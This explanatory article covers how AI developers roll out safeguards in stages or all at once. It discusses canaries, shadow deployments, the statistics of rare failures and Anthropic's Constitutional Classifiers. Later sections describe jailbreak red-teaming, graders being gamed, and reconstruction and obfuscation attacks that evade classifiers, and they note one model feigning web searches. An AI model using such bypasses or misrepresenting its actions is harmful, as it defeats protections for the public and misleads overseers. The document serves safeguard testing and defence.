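# Staged or simultaneous: how new safety measures are introduced across AI products

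## What does it mean to introduce a safety measure in stages?

A safety measure, or safeguard, is anything an AI developer adds to a product to reduce harm, such as a filter on the requests people send to a chatbot. In a staged rollout, the developer first applies the measure to some of the users, traffic, regions or products, then widens it if the early results look good. In a simultaneous deployment, the developer switches it on for every intended user and product at once. Software companies have long faced this choice with every update, but a safeguard differs from most updates because people can come to harm while they wait for it.

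### Kinds of safety measure

A misuse classifier is a separate program that estimates whether a conversation concerns something forbidden, such as making a chemical weapon. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built one that works in two steps. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier. When a classifier flags a request, the product can refuse it or fall back to a less capable model.

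In refusal training, developers train the model further on examples of harmful requests and suitable replies, so that it declines such requests without any filter. Monitoring means looking for patterns across many requests. The UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), gives the example of a user whose requests a filter blocks several times within a short period; the developer may then warn the user, limit the account or ban it. An age predictor estimates from a person's account and conversations whether they are a minor, and moves likely minors to a stricter version of the product. A watermark is a mark in generated text or images that identifies their origin. Some are visible and others can be detected only with a statistical test, as Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*.

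Some safety measures are easier to stage than others. A classifier runs separately from the model, so an engineer can switch it on for one request in a hundred. Refusal training changes the model itself, so staging it requires the developer to serve two versions at once. A watermark mostly protects people who never use the product but later come across the picture. Its coverage (the share of the relevant users, traffic and products on which a measure is active) therefore depends on how many pictures carry the mark, regardless of who made them.

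All of these measures make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a harmless request or user that the measure blocks or restricts, such as a nurse who asks about a lethal dose or an adult whom an age predictor classifies as fourteen. A miss is a harmful request or a person at risk that the measure fails to catch.

### From offline test to full launch

Before developers apply a measure to live traffic, they test it offline on stored material. They can count misses directly in these tests because they assembled the attacks themselves and know which items the measure should catch. Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers, a set of misuse classifiers for Claude, this way. The classifiers reduced the success rate of a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards) from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also estimates the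 effect on ordinary users, based on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

*Canarying Releases*, Google's guide to releasing software safely, explains that in software generally, some defects appear only under real traffic, because offline test environments differ from the live service and tests rarely cover every situation.

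The least disruptive way to test a safety measure on real traffic is a shadow deployment, in which the measure runs on live requests and records its decisions while every user gets the ordinary answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran Anthropic's newer classifiers this way and found that they flagged 0.05 percent of the traffic, or about one in 2,000. Google describes a similar method called traffic teeing, in which engineers copy live requests to a second system and discard its responses. Because a shadow deployment blocks nothing, no user loses an answer, but no one is protected, and the developer doesn't learn whether people would rephrase, complain or leave after a block. Someone also has to read the flagged requests to find out how many were harmless, since the flag rate doesn't measure that.

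In a canary, the change takes effect for only a small share of live traffic. Google defines a canary as a deployment that covers part of a service for a limited time and ends with a decision on whether to continue the rollout. Engineers compare the canary with the control, which is the traffic that has not received the change. If the canary does clearly worse, they can order a rollback, which restores the previous version. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20 percent of the requests it handles. Releasing it to everyone would make 20 percent of all requests fail, while a 5 percent canary would keep the failure rate across the whole service to 1 percent.

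After a canary that shows no problems, the developer widens the rollout. It can raise the percentage of users, or it can go group by group, for example one country before the next, business customers before the public, or the chat app before the API (the interface through which other companies build the model into their own products). A random 5 percent of users should resemble the other 95 percent, but users in one country share a language and laws that the next country may not, so results from the first may not apply to the second. A measure can also go model by model. In April 2026 Anthropic put new guardrails against cyberattacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7. It planned to use what it learned for a later, broad release of its more capable Mythos models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

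Simultaneous deployment skips the gradual widening to more users, but testing can still come first. A developer can test a classifier offline, run it in shadow for a month and then switch it on for everyone at once, which leaves no control group. The developer can still compare the period before with the period after, but Google considers such comparisons risky because people use a service differently at weekends and on working days, regardless of what the engineers change. The developer can restore the control by deliberately leaving some users, called a holdout group, without the measure, but those users go unprotected in the meantime.

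### Staging a model and staging a safeguard

Much of the writing on staged release in AI concerns models. In an early case, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes, from smaller to larger, over nine months in 2019, while it studied the model internally and with outside partners. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes the intervals as time for work that lowers risk, such as watching for malicious users and researching possible harms. The GPT-2 release caused some debate, but other researchers have continued to recommend staging. Staging can also fail, as it did in 2022, when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, leaked within 12 days. Anthropic has staged a model by customer. Quartz (2026) reported in April that only a select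 group of companies had access to Claude Mythos Preview.

The UK government advises developers to deploy models in small-scale or reversible ways first, so that they can notice harm before it grows too large or becomes unavoidable. Gipiškis and colleagues add that when only a few selected customers use a model on a hosted service, the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. People outside the first stage cannot use the model, but they are also mostly safe from it, since few others can use it against them.

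Unlike a staged model release, a staged safeguard leaves users outside the first stage exposed to the harm it should prevent. If a developer tries an age predictor on 5 percent of accounts, the teenagers among the other 95 percent keep the adult version for as long as the trial lasts. Starting small is a cautious way to release a model, but with a safeguard it is cautious only about the measure's own mistakes. Rollback also differs, because withdrawing a dangerous hosted model ends the danger from it, while withdrawing a faulty safeguard brings back the danger that was there before.

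### Harm caused and harm missed

Staging limits the harm that a measure itself causes, including false positives and outages in which a broken filter stops the product from working. Google's rule of thumb for ordinary software, that damage is proportional to the traffic exposed to the defect, also applies here.

A smaller first stage does not reduce the harm from misses. Suppose that a new classifier fails to recognise a request for help with a fraud. The fraudster gets his answer, but he would have got it without the classifier too. A smaller first stage only reduces the number of requests that the classifier could stop.

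Simple arithmetic shows the trade-off. Suppose a product receives *N* harmless and *H* harmful requests a day, and the measure has coverage *c*, false positive rate *f* and catch rate *d*. Each day, the measure wrongly blocks *c* × *f* × *N* requests, and *H* × (1 − *c* × *d*) harmful requests get through. For example, an imaginary product might receive 10 million harmless and 1,000 harmful requests a day, with the harmful ones spread evenly over the traffic, and use a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of the harmless requests and stops 90 percent of the harmful ones.

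| Coverage | Harmless requests blocked per day | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 percent | 250 | 45 | 955 |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 900 | 100 |

Compared with a full launch, each day of the 5 percent trial avoids 4,750 wrongful blocks but lets through 855 harmful requests that the classifier would have stopped. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the requests are about. If a defect made the classifier block 20 percent of harmless requests, a full launch would block 2 million of them a day, compared with 100,000 in the trial. Staging is most useful while a defect of that size is a real possibility. Once a shadow deployment has shown that the measure flags very little, a canary is less necessary as protection against wrongful blocks, although it can still reveal an outage or an unexpected reaction from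 users.

Missed attacks can become new harm in two situations. The smaller one is when a new classifier replaces an old one and lets through attacks that the old one caught. A canary release limits this damage, just as it limits the damage from false positives.

The larger exception arises when a developer releases a new model because the safeguard exists. The developer would not have released the model without the safeguard, so an attacker who bypasses it gains abilities they could not otherwise have had from that model. Anthropic introduced its cyber guardrails to prepare for a release of this kind. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Opus 4.7 came with safeguards that automatically detect and block requests for prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity work, and that security professionals could apply for access through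 a verification programme. During training the company had also experimented with ways to limit the model's cyber abilities, so a safeguard failure on Opus 4.7 should do less damage than the same failure on a Mythos model.

In such a case it makes sense to release the model in stages but apply the safeguard to everyone who has it. Leaving some of the first users uncovered would mean accepting the risk that made the safeguard a condition of release.

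### Who favours staging, and for what

Engineers who run large services treat any change, including a new safeguard, as a possible source of failure. On that view, a safeguard should first go through a canary, which is a trial on a small part of the service. Google accepts that an instant launch everywhere might be acceptable if the team can detect and repair defects quickly, but considers a canary safer. The argument for simultaneous deployment is that a trial leaves some people unprotected. The UK government comes close to this position on tools that defend against harms from a developer's own system. It wants special efforts to have them available at or before the system's release, and accepts that the release may have to wait for them. The same government document recommends deploying models on a small scale first, which is consistent because both recommendations aim to keep a model from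 being deployed before its protections are ready.

Experts have also assessed staging, though again for models. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) approached 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 76 completed the survey. Respondents rated how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk to society and could give their reasons in writing. One measure was to deploy powerful models in stages, starting with few applications and users and widening access as monitoring increases confidence in the model's safety.

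Experts favoured staged deployment because it allows developers to detect risks early, watch real-world effects on a smaller scale and adapt their mitigations before the full release. Several pointed out that other industries and software developers already work this way. Experts also warned that some risks may emerge only at larger scale or among more diverse users, and that bad actors could wait for the full release before attempting anything serious. Several noted that the approach does not fit open-source models, and one said that early access for a few creates inequality. Another concern was that the early stages could pass without incident but miss a major risk, giving false assurance.

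These comments are a useful list of arguments but a weak measure of support. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Real rollouts seldom meet all of these conditions. People from industry made up 7.9 percent of respondents, against 17.2 percent of those invited, so probably few respondents had experience running a rollout. The summaries refer to "multiple" or "several" experts without giving numbers. The study's eight priority measures include filtering inputs and outputs, which is itself a safeguard, but not staged deployment.

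The early detection that staged model releases allow applies only partly to safeguards. Blocked requests leave a record that reviewers can sample to estimate how many were harmless, but harmful requests that the safeguard misses aren't flagged. Staging a safeguard also allows time to adapt, but the burden of the delay falls on different people, who wait for protection rather than for a useful model. The objection about inequality changes too, because people left out of the first stage go without protection while those included bear the false positives.

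The objection about scale applies fully to safeguards, because a filter that works for one group of users may fail for another. The worry about false assurance applies too, perhaps more strongly, since a small trial may contain too few harmful requests to reveal a miss. A bad actor does not have to wait while a safeguard is still spreading, because he can use an account or product that it has not yet reached. Open models are the hardest case, because a user who downloads the weights can weaken or disable controls such as content filters, as Solaiman notes, and the developer can then no longer stage a rollout.

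## How much can a small trial detect?

A trial can reveal a fault only if the fault occurs while the trial is running. Suppose that a new safety measure fails with probability *p* in each conversation, independently of all the others. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* conversations in a row go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the trial contains at least one failure is therefore

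1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For small *p*, the term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which drops to 5 percent when *n* × *p* reaches about 3. A trial therefore needs roughly 3/*p* conversations to have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one failure.

The same arithmetic gives statisticians the rule of three. If a trial of *n* conversations has no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95 percent probability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to safety tests of AI models and traces it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent at this standard takes 299 conversations without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million.

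### A one-in-a-million failure

A hypothetical product has 10 million conversations a day, and its new self-harm filter cuts off someone asking for emergency help in one of every million conversations. A canary on 1 percent of traffic handles 100,000 conversations a day, so it would have to run for 30 days to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such failure. A full deployment would reach the same chance in about 7 hours.

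| Failure rate | Conversations needed for a 95 percent chance of one failure | Time in a 1 percent canary | Time at full deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 8 years | 30 days |

Either way, the first failure takes one million conversations on average. Full deployment reaches that number in under two and a half hours and the canary in ten days, but in both cases one person has lost their answer. Staging reduces the number of failures that follow. If the team needs two days to investigate and roll back, about 20 more failures occur at full scale, compared with an average of 0.2 in the canary. This reduction applies to harm the filter causes, not to attacks it misses.

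The team gets this benefit only if it runs the canary long enough. The failure has about a 50 percent chance of occurring during a week-long canary. If it doesn't occur then, the team releases the filter to everyone and the first failure happens at full scale.

A clean trial is still some evidence. Kaur's method measures how much by comparing how probable a clean result would be under two possible failure rates. If the higher rate is one in a million and the lower is one in two million, a clean day in the canary reduces the odds of the higher rate by only 5 percent, while a clean month reduces them by nearly 80 percent. Clean results are much stronger evidence when the failure is common. Kaur calculates that 458 clean trials are enough to cut the odds of a 1 percent failure rate, relative to a rate of half a percent, by a factor of ten.

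Estimating how often a failure happens also takes more samples than seeing it once. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), a reliable estimate of a one-in-100,000 event may take about a million samples, roughly three times as many as a team needs for a good chance of seeing it once. Large services have far more traffic than the imaginary product, so a one-in-a-million behaviour may occur there thousands of times a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues therefore expect events that developers never saw in testing to become prominent once the public uses a model.

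The calculation so far assumes that someone notices every failure. If user complaints and reviewers together pick up only one in ten, the canary needs 300 days for a 95 percent chance of a noticed failure. Full deployment needs three days, during which about 30 people are cut off. Detection also takes longer if a team recognises a new kind of fault only after seeing several cases. Even if every failure is noticed, a 95 percent chance of ten cases requires nearly 16 million conversations, or five months in the canary and a day and a half at full scale.

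*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, separates the problem of collecting enough conversations from the problem of auditing them sensitively enough to find the misbehaviour they contain. More traffic solves the first problem but makes the audit more laborious, because there is more to read.

### Why false positives are easier to measure than misses

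Harmless requests are common, so a trial soon includes enough of them to measure how often the classifier blocks one by mistake. In the earlier example, the product receives 10 million harmless and 1,000 harmful requests a day. In a 1 percent canary, the classifier flags an average of 59 requests a day, 50 harmless and 9 harmful. Reviewers can read all 59 in an afternoon and count the mistakes. The estimate of the false positive rate is accurate to within about 28 percent after one day and about 5 percent after a month.

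The canary also receives a tenth harmful request, which the classifier misses. It is one of nearly 100,000 unflagged requests, and reviewers would have to read 95 percent of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Even if reviewers knew which ten requests were harmful, the sample would be too small to estimate the catch rate precisely, since nine catches out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56 percent to nearly 100 percent.

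Some labels do arrive eventually, for instance when a victim reports a fraud or the police contact the company. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) studied how such delays affect machine learning models that an operator retrains as the data change. Their system puts every retrained model through a two-stage canary, but it can compare accuracy only on cases whose correct answer is already known, so if labels take two weeks to arrive, the comparison is two weeks behind. Checks that need no labels, such as one for corrupted input, can run immediately. An operator of a misuse classifier can therefore see a jump in blocked requests at once, but may not see a drop in the catch rate for weeks.

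Sadeghian and colleagues also tested the system without the canary. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the penalty for one wrong prediction, the system scored better without the canary on 11 of 13 data streams. But the scoring weighted all wrong predictions equally, so the result is a poor guide for a safeguard whose rare failures are the most serious.

Live traffic reveals little about misses, so developers measure them mainly by running their own attacks. In an illustrative calculation, Kaur considers an attack campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, that failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed test set with a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the campaign succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe systems, its failure would provide no evidence. These attacks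 show how the safety measure handles methods the testers know, which may differ from what real users send.

### How large must the canary be?

Many faults appear as a change in a rate rather than as a single event. Engineers then compare the canary with its control group and ask whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Statistical power is the probability that the comparison detects a real difference of a given size. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs approximately

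*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

conversations. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to a power of 80 percent.

Suppose the current classifier wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of harmless conversations and its replacement blocks 0.1 percent. The formula gives about 47,000 conversations per group, which a 1 percent canary on the imaginary product collects in 11 hours. If a bug makes the replacement block 20 percent, a few dozen conversations are enough. But if the rate rises only from 0.05 to 0.055 percent, each group needs 3.3 million conversations, which takes 33 days. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed.

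Measuring misses requires a small sample, but one that is slow and difficult to collect. By the formula, each group needs about 200 harmful requests to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 80 percent. The canary receives ten a day, so this takes 20 days, and reviewers must identify every one of those requests in both groups.

A small trial is therefore best at finding large and common faults, including some that offline tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated upgrades to a robot's skills and found that running the new versions in shadow revealed 40 percent of the regressions that sandbox tests could not detect. The percentage may be quite different for a classifier on a chat service, but the result suggests that even a trial that changes nothing for users can add to offline tests.

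### Looking at the data more than once

The sample-size formula assumes that the team collects the planned number of conversations and then looks at the result once. But engineers watch a canary continuously so they can stop a bad release early, and each additional look is another chance to mistake random variation for a real fault. If a test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and the team applies it at ten evenly spaced points, the risk of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 percent. Sequential tests require stronger evidence at every look, which keeps the total risk at 5 percent however often the team checks.

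*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a rollout system that the ride-hailing company Uber built around such a test. In the paper's example, a feature goes to 1, 5, 20, 50 and then 100 percent of users, one stage per day. Until the last stage, a control group of the same size keeps the old version. The system leaves the remaining users out of its analysis, because combining results across days can be misleading when the groups' relative sizes change.

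The test itself is a mixture sequential probability ratio test. It calculates how probable the data would be if there were a real difference, averaged over many possible sizes of difference, and divides this by how probable they would be if there were none. The resulting interval around the observed difference is

± √{ [*V*(*V* + *τ*)/*τ*] × [−2 ln *α* − ln(*V*/(*V* + *τ*))] }

where *V* is the estimated variance of the observed difference, *τ* expresses how large a real difference the developers expect, and *α* is the tolerated risk of a false alarm. When the interval no longer includes zero, the system raises an alert. With *α* at 5 percent, the interval always extends at least three standard errors to either side, compared with 1.96 for a single planned look.

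Continuous checking therefore requires more data in the worst case. By Zhao and colleagues' approximation, detecting the doubling from 0.05 to 0.1 percent with 80 percent power takes about 76,000 conversations per group instead of 47,000. But the team can stop much earlier when the fault is large.

The test also assumes that observations are independent, which is rarely true because one person may use a product many times. Zhao and colleagues checked this by randomly splitting users of the same version into two groups and testing for a difference every hour for a week. False alarms exceeded the 5 percent limit when they treated each event as independent. They corrected this by dividing users into ten random partitions, recalculating the average with each partition left out in turn, and using the variation between these averages to measure uncertainty. Counts of flags from a misuse classifier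 need a similar correction, since one persistent user can account for many of them.

The system must also decide when to widen the rollout. Zhao and colleagues compare three rules:

- The time-based rule moves to the next stage on schedule unless there has been an alert.
- The power-based rule chooses the size of the next stage so that the trial will have enough data to detect a difference the developers specified beforehand.
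- The risk-based rule chooses the largest next stage for which the estimated probability of an unacceptable loss stays below a limit.

They tested the rules on data from a real rollout, using a yes-or-no metric that was positive in about 70 percent of sessions. When they added an artificial change averaging 5 percent, all three rules detected it in at least 97 percent of 200 simulated rollouts, after an average of about 9,000 to 11,000 observations. The risk-based rule needed 44 hours on average, compared with 58 for the slower of two time-based schedules. These results are good, but they are for a metric that most sessions affect. Harmful requests in the imaginary product make up only one in 10,000, so a test on 10,000 conversations would include about one.

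Zhao and colleagues warn that the absence of an alert doesn't prove a feature flawless, because the sample may be too small. The time-based rule is most vulnerable to this problem, since it widens the rollout whenever there has been no alert. However, the one-in-a-million failure is much more likely to appear under the five-day schedule than in a canary that stays at 1 percent, because the rollout widens. The chance that the first failure occurs is 45 percent by the end of the second day and 93 percent by the end of the third, when the filter covers a fifth of the traffic. Whether the team stops there depends on whether it notices a single case, which a test for changes in a rate would not flag.

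Developers can also keep testing until the chance of an unfamiliar failure is acceptably low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a running upper bound on the probability that the next input causes a kind of failure not seen before. Developers choose a threshold in advance and stop testing once the bound falls below it, and the method limits the risk of stopping too early. The bound has to depend on the test results, because without them there could always be many rare failures still to come. In its basic form, the method assumes all inputs come independently from the same distribution, so it does not cover changes in what people ask for after launch.

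### Forecasting failures that have not happened

The methods described so far count failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure how close a model comes to failing, then extrapolate to a larger number of requests. A model that refuses a harmful request in one test may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. Each request has an elicitation probability, their term for the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is much higher for some requests than for others, and much of the risk at deployment comes from the requests where it is highest.

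To make the forecast, the researchers first estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test request and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Next, they take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, such points often lie close to a straight line. Finally, they extend the line. A test with 1,000 requests shows how the elicitation probability grows from the top 1 percent of requests to the top 0.1 percent, and the extended line gives an estimate for the top 0.001 percent, the worst request one would expect among 100,000.

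To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They then forecast how Claude models would respond to the worst requests in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single worst request, 72 percent of forecasts were that close across all the test sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they suggest a launch is safe.

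They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request works reliably, because many small probabilities add up. A trial that tests only for a reliable jailbreak would miss this risk.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to warn a developer that a problem will probably appear, but not to decide between two similar launch dates. The line depends on only ten points, so a different test set can change it considerably. The largest deployment in the experiments was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular service may handle billions of requests. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They measured language models, not separate classifiers, though a classifier's score could in principle serve the same purpose because it also shows how close a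 harmful request came to passing.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later showed, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, how the assumption of similar requests can fail. They applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Their mathematical analysis identifies one cause that more careful curve fitting cannot remove. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in deployment, the fitted line describes only the other prompts. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A test set of 44 usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least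 one.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune it so that its worst results follow the line more closely, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main settings, a password-guarding game and a simulated maze with traps. They built both settings so that the original forecast would usually fail. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether the method works for the much larger models that companies deploy.

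Other researchers try to measure rare outputs with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which makes harmful answers more frequent during the test and then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* devotes more computation to unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is infeasible, and develops better ways to score such estimates. These techniques help when testers know which behaviour they are looking for, but they can't make up for kinds of request that are missing from the test set.

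Replaying real conversations makes such gaps less likely. Williams and colleagues took conversations from earlier versions of ChatGPT, removed the last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. No user saw the new answers, much as in a shadow deployment. The researchers used these answers to forecast how often the newer models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against live traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, but some forecasts were much worse. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and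 live environments, such as tools that behaved differently. On average across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, although they did better where rates had changed substantially.

A developer could replay stored conversations through a new classifier in the same way and measure its false positives before any user encounters it. Rare failures would remain hard to find. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and still relies on deliberate attacks and targeted tests for anything rarer.

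## What do trials on live traffic look like in practice?

Anthropic has described two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers in enough detail to trace their testing from the first attacks on a prototype to a month on live traffic. Most of the steps measured either false positives or misses, but not both, and some of the best results came from different versions of the system.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

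Sharma, Tong and colleagues built the first system, which puts two classifiers around the chatbot. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it. The product cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. They trained both classifiers on conversations that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

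The team began with a deliberately strict prototype and paid outsiders to attack it, a practice known as red-teaming. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and 183 took an active part. They were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. The team offered up to $15,000 per report. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and submitted 113 reports, but no reported method got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

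This step measured misses under conditions fairly generous to the attackers, who knew the system's design and could learn which of their answers had passed. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is still compatible with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. That limit is rough because the rule treats every hour as an independent trial, while attackers learn as they go.

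The count of misses also depended on how answers were graded. A language model compared each answer with a list of expected details, and the most successful participants mainly exploited this grading method. Some asked a harmless-sounding version of the question, and others got the tested model to write answers so long that they happened to include enough of the expected phrases. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

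The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. The team then built a more practical version, with a longer list of permitted topics and classifiers based on a smaller model. They searched for the combination of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping refusals within fixed limits. For example, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

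The remaining results for the first system are for this practical version, which covered only chemical weapons. Participants in the bounty programme never attacked it. Instead, Anthropic measured the drop in jailbreak success, from 86 to 4.4 percent, using 10,000 generated prompts, including some designed to get past classifiers. An automated test can cover many known techniques quickly, but it doesn't include a person who studies a refusal and tries something new.

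Refusals, the measure of false positives, rose by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The rise was not statistically significant, but it could still be real. If the unprotected model refuses 1 percent of conversations, for example, detecting a rise of 0.38 points with 80 percent power takes about 13,000 conversations in each group.

Refusals rose by more than the average for questions about chemistry. The average also depends on the safeguard's scope. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74 percent.

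The practical version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. A false positive affects only the person who receives it, but the extra computation is needed for every conversation the classifiers check, so the total grows with coverage even if nobody asks anything harmful.

Before putting the classifiers on its products, Anthropic ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025 that involved eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the attempt. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, which a five-day demonstration would have missed.

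The demonstration ran on a live system, but most of its traffic came from people trying to break it, so it provided a lot of evidence about misses and very little about false positives. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a real product, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weakness.

### The second generation and its shadow deployment

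Further tests revealed two ways around the first classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a forbidden question into harmless pieces, for instance across the functions of a program, and asks the model to put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, perhaps by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier that sees only the answer doesn't flag it.

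Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It cost 50 percent more to run than the earlier classifiers. To reduce the cost, they used a two-stage cascade, which runs a cheap check before the expensive one.

In the final system, the first check is a linear probe. As a model writes, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. This is cheap because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. The probe also averages its score over recent tokens (words or parts of words), so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

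final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe can afford many false alarms because it only sends a conversation to the second stage and never refuses one by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which would be 550,000 conversations a day on a product with 10 million. The full system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1 percent to computing costs.

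The 0.05 percent is an upper limit on the false positive rate, because the flags include any harmful requests that the system correctly identified. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic calls the figure a refusal rate on harmless queries and says it is 87 percent lower than for the original system, but neither description is quite right.

The 87 percent comes from a comparison with the 0.38 percentage points in the first paper, which were measured with different thresholds and a different list of forbidden topics. Cunningham and colleagues also report that a first-generation system flagged 0.073 percent of production traffic. The new system flags about a third less than that. A two-stage version without the probe flagged 0.036 percent, but cost about eight times as much to run as the final system.

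To look for attacks the system missed, the team again relied on paid attackers, who spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, the paper's term for an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Attackers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the first-generation system in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times as many per attempt.

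The counts are small, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally robust, a difference at least this large in the new one's favour would still occur about 15 percent of the time. The result also depends on who attacks. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

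| Step | Kind of mistake measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the strict prototype | Misses | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| 10,000 generated jailbreaks | Misses | Success rate fell from 86 to 4.4 percent |
| 5,000 sampled conversations | False positives | Refusals rose by 0.38 points, not significant |
| Public demonstration | Misses | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours |
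| One-month shadow deployment | False positives (upper limit) | 0.05 percent of traffic flagged |
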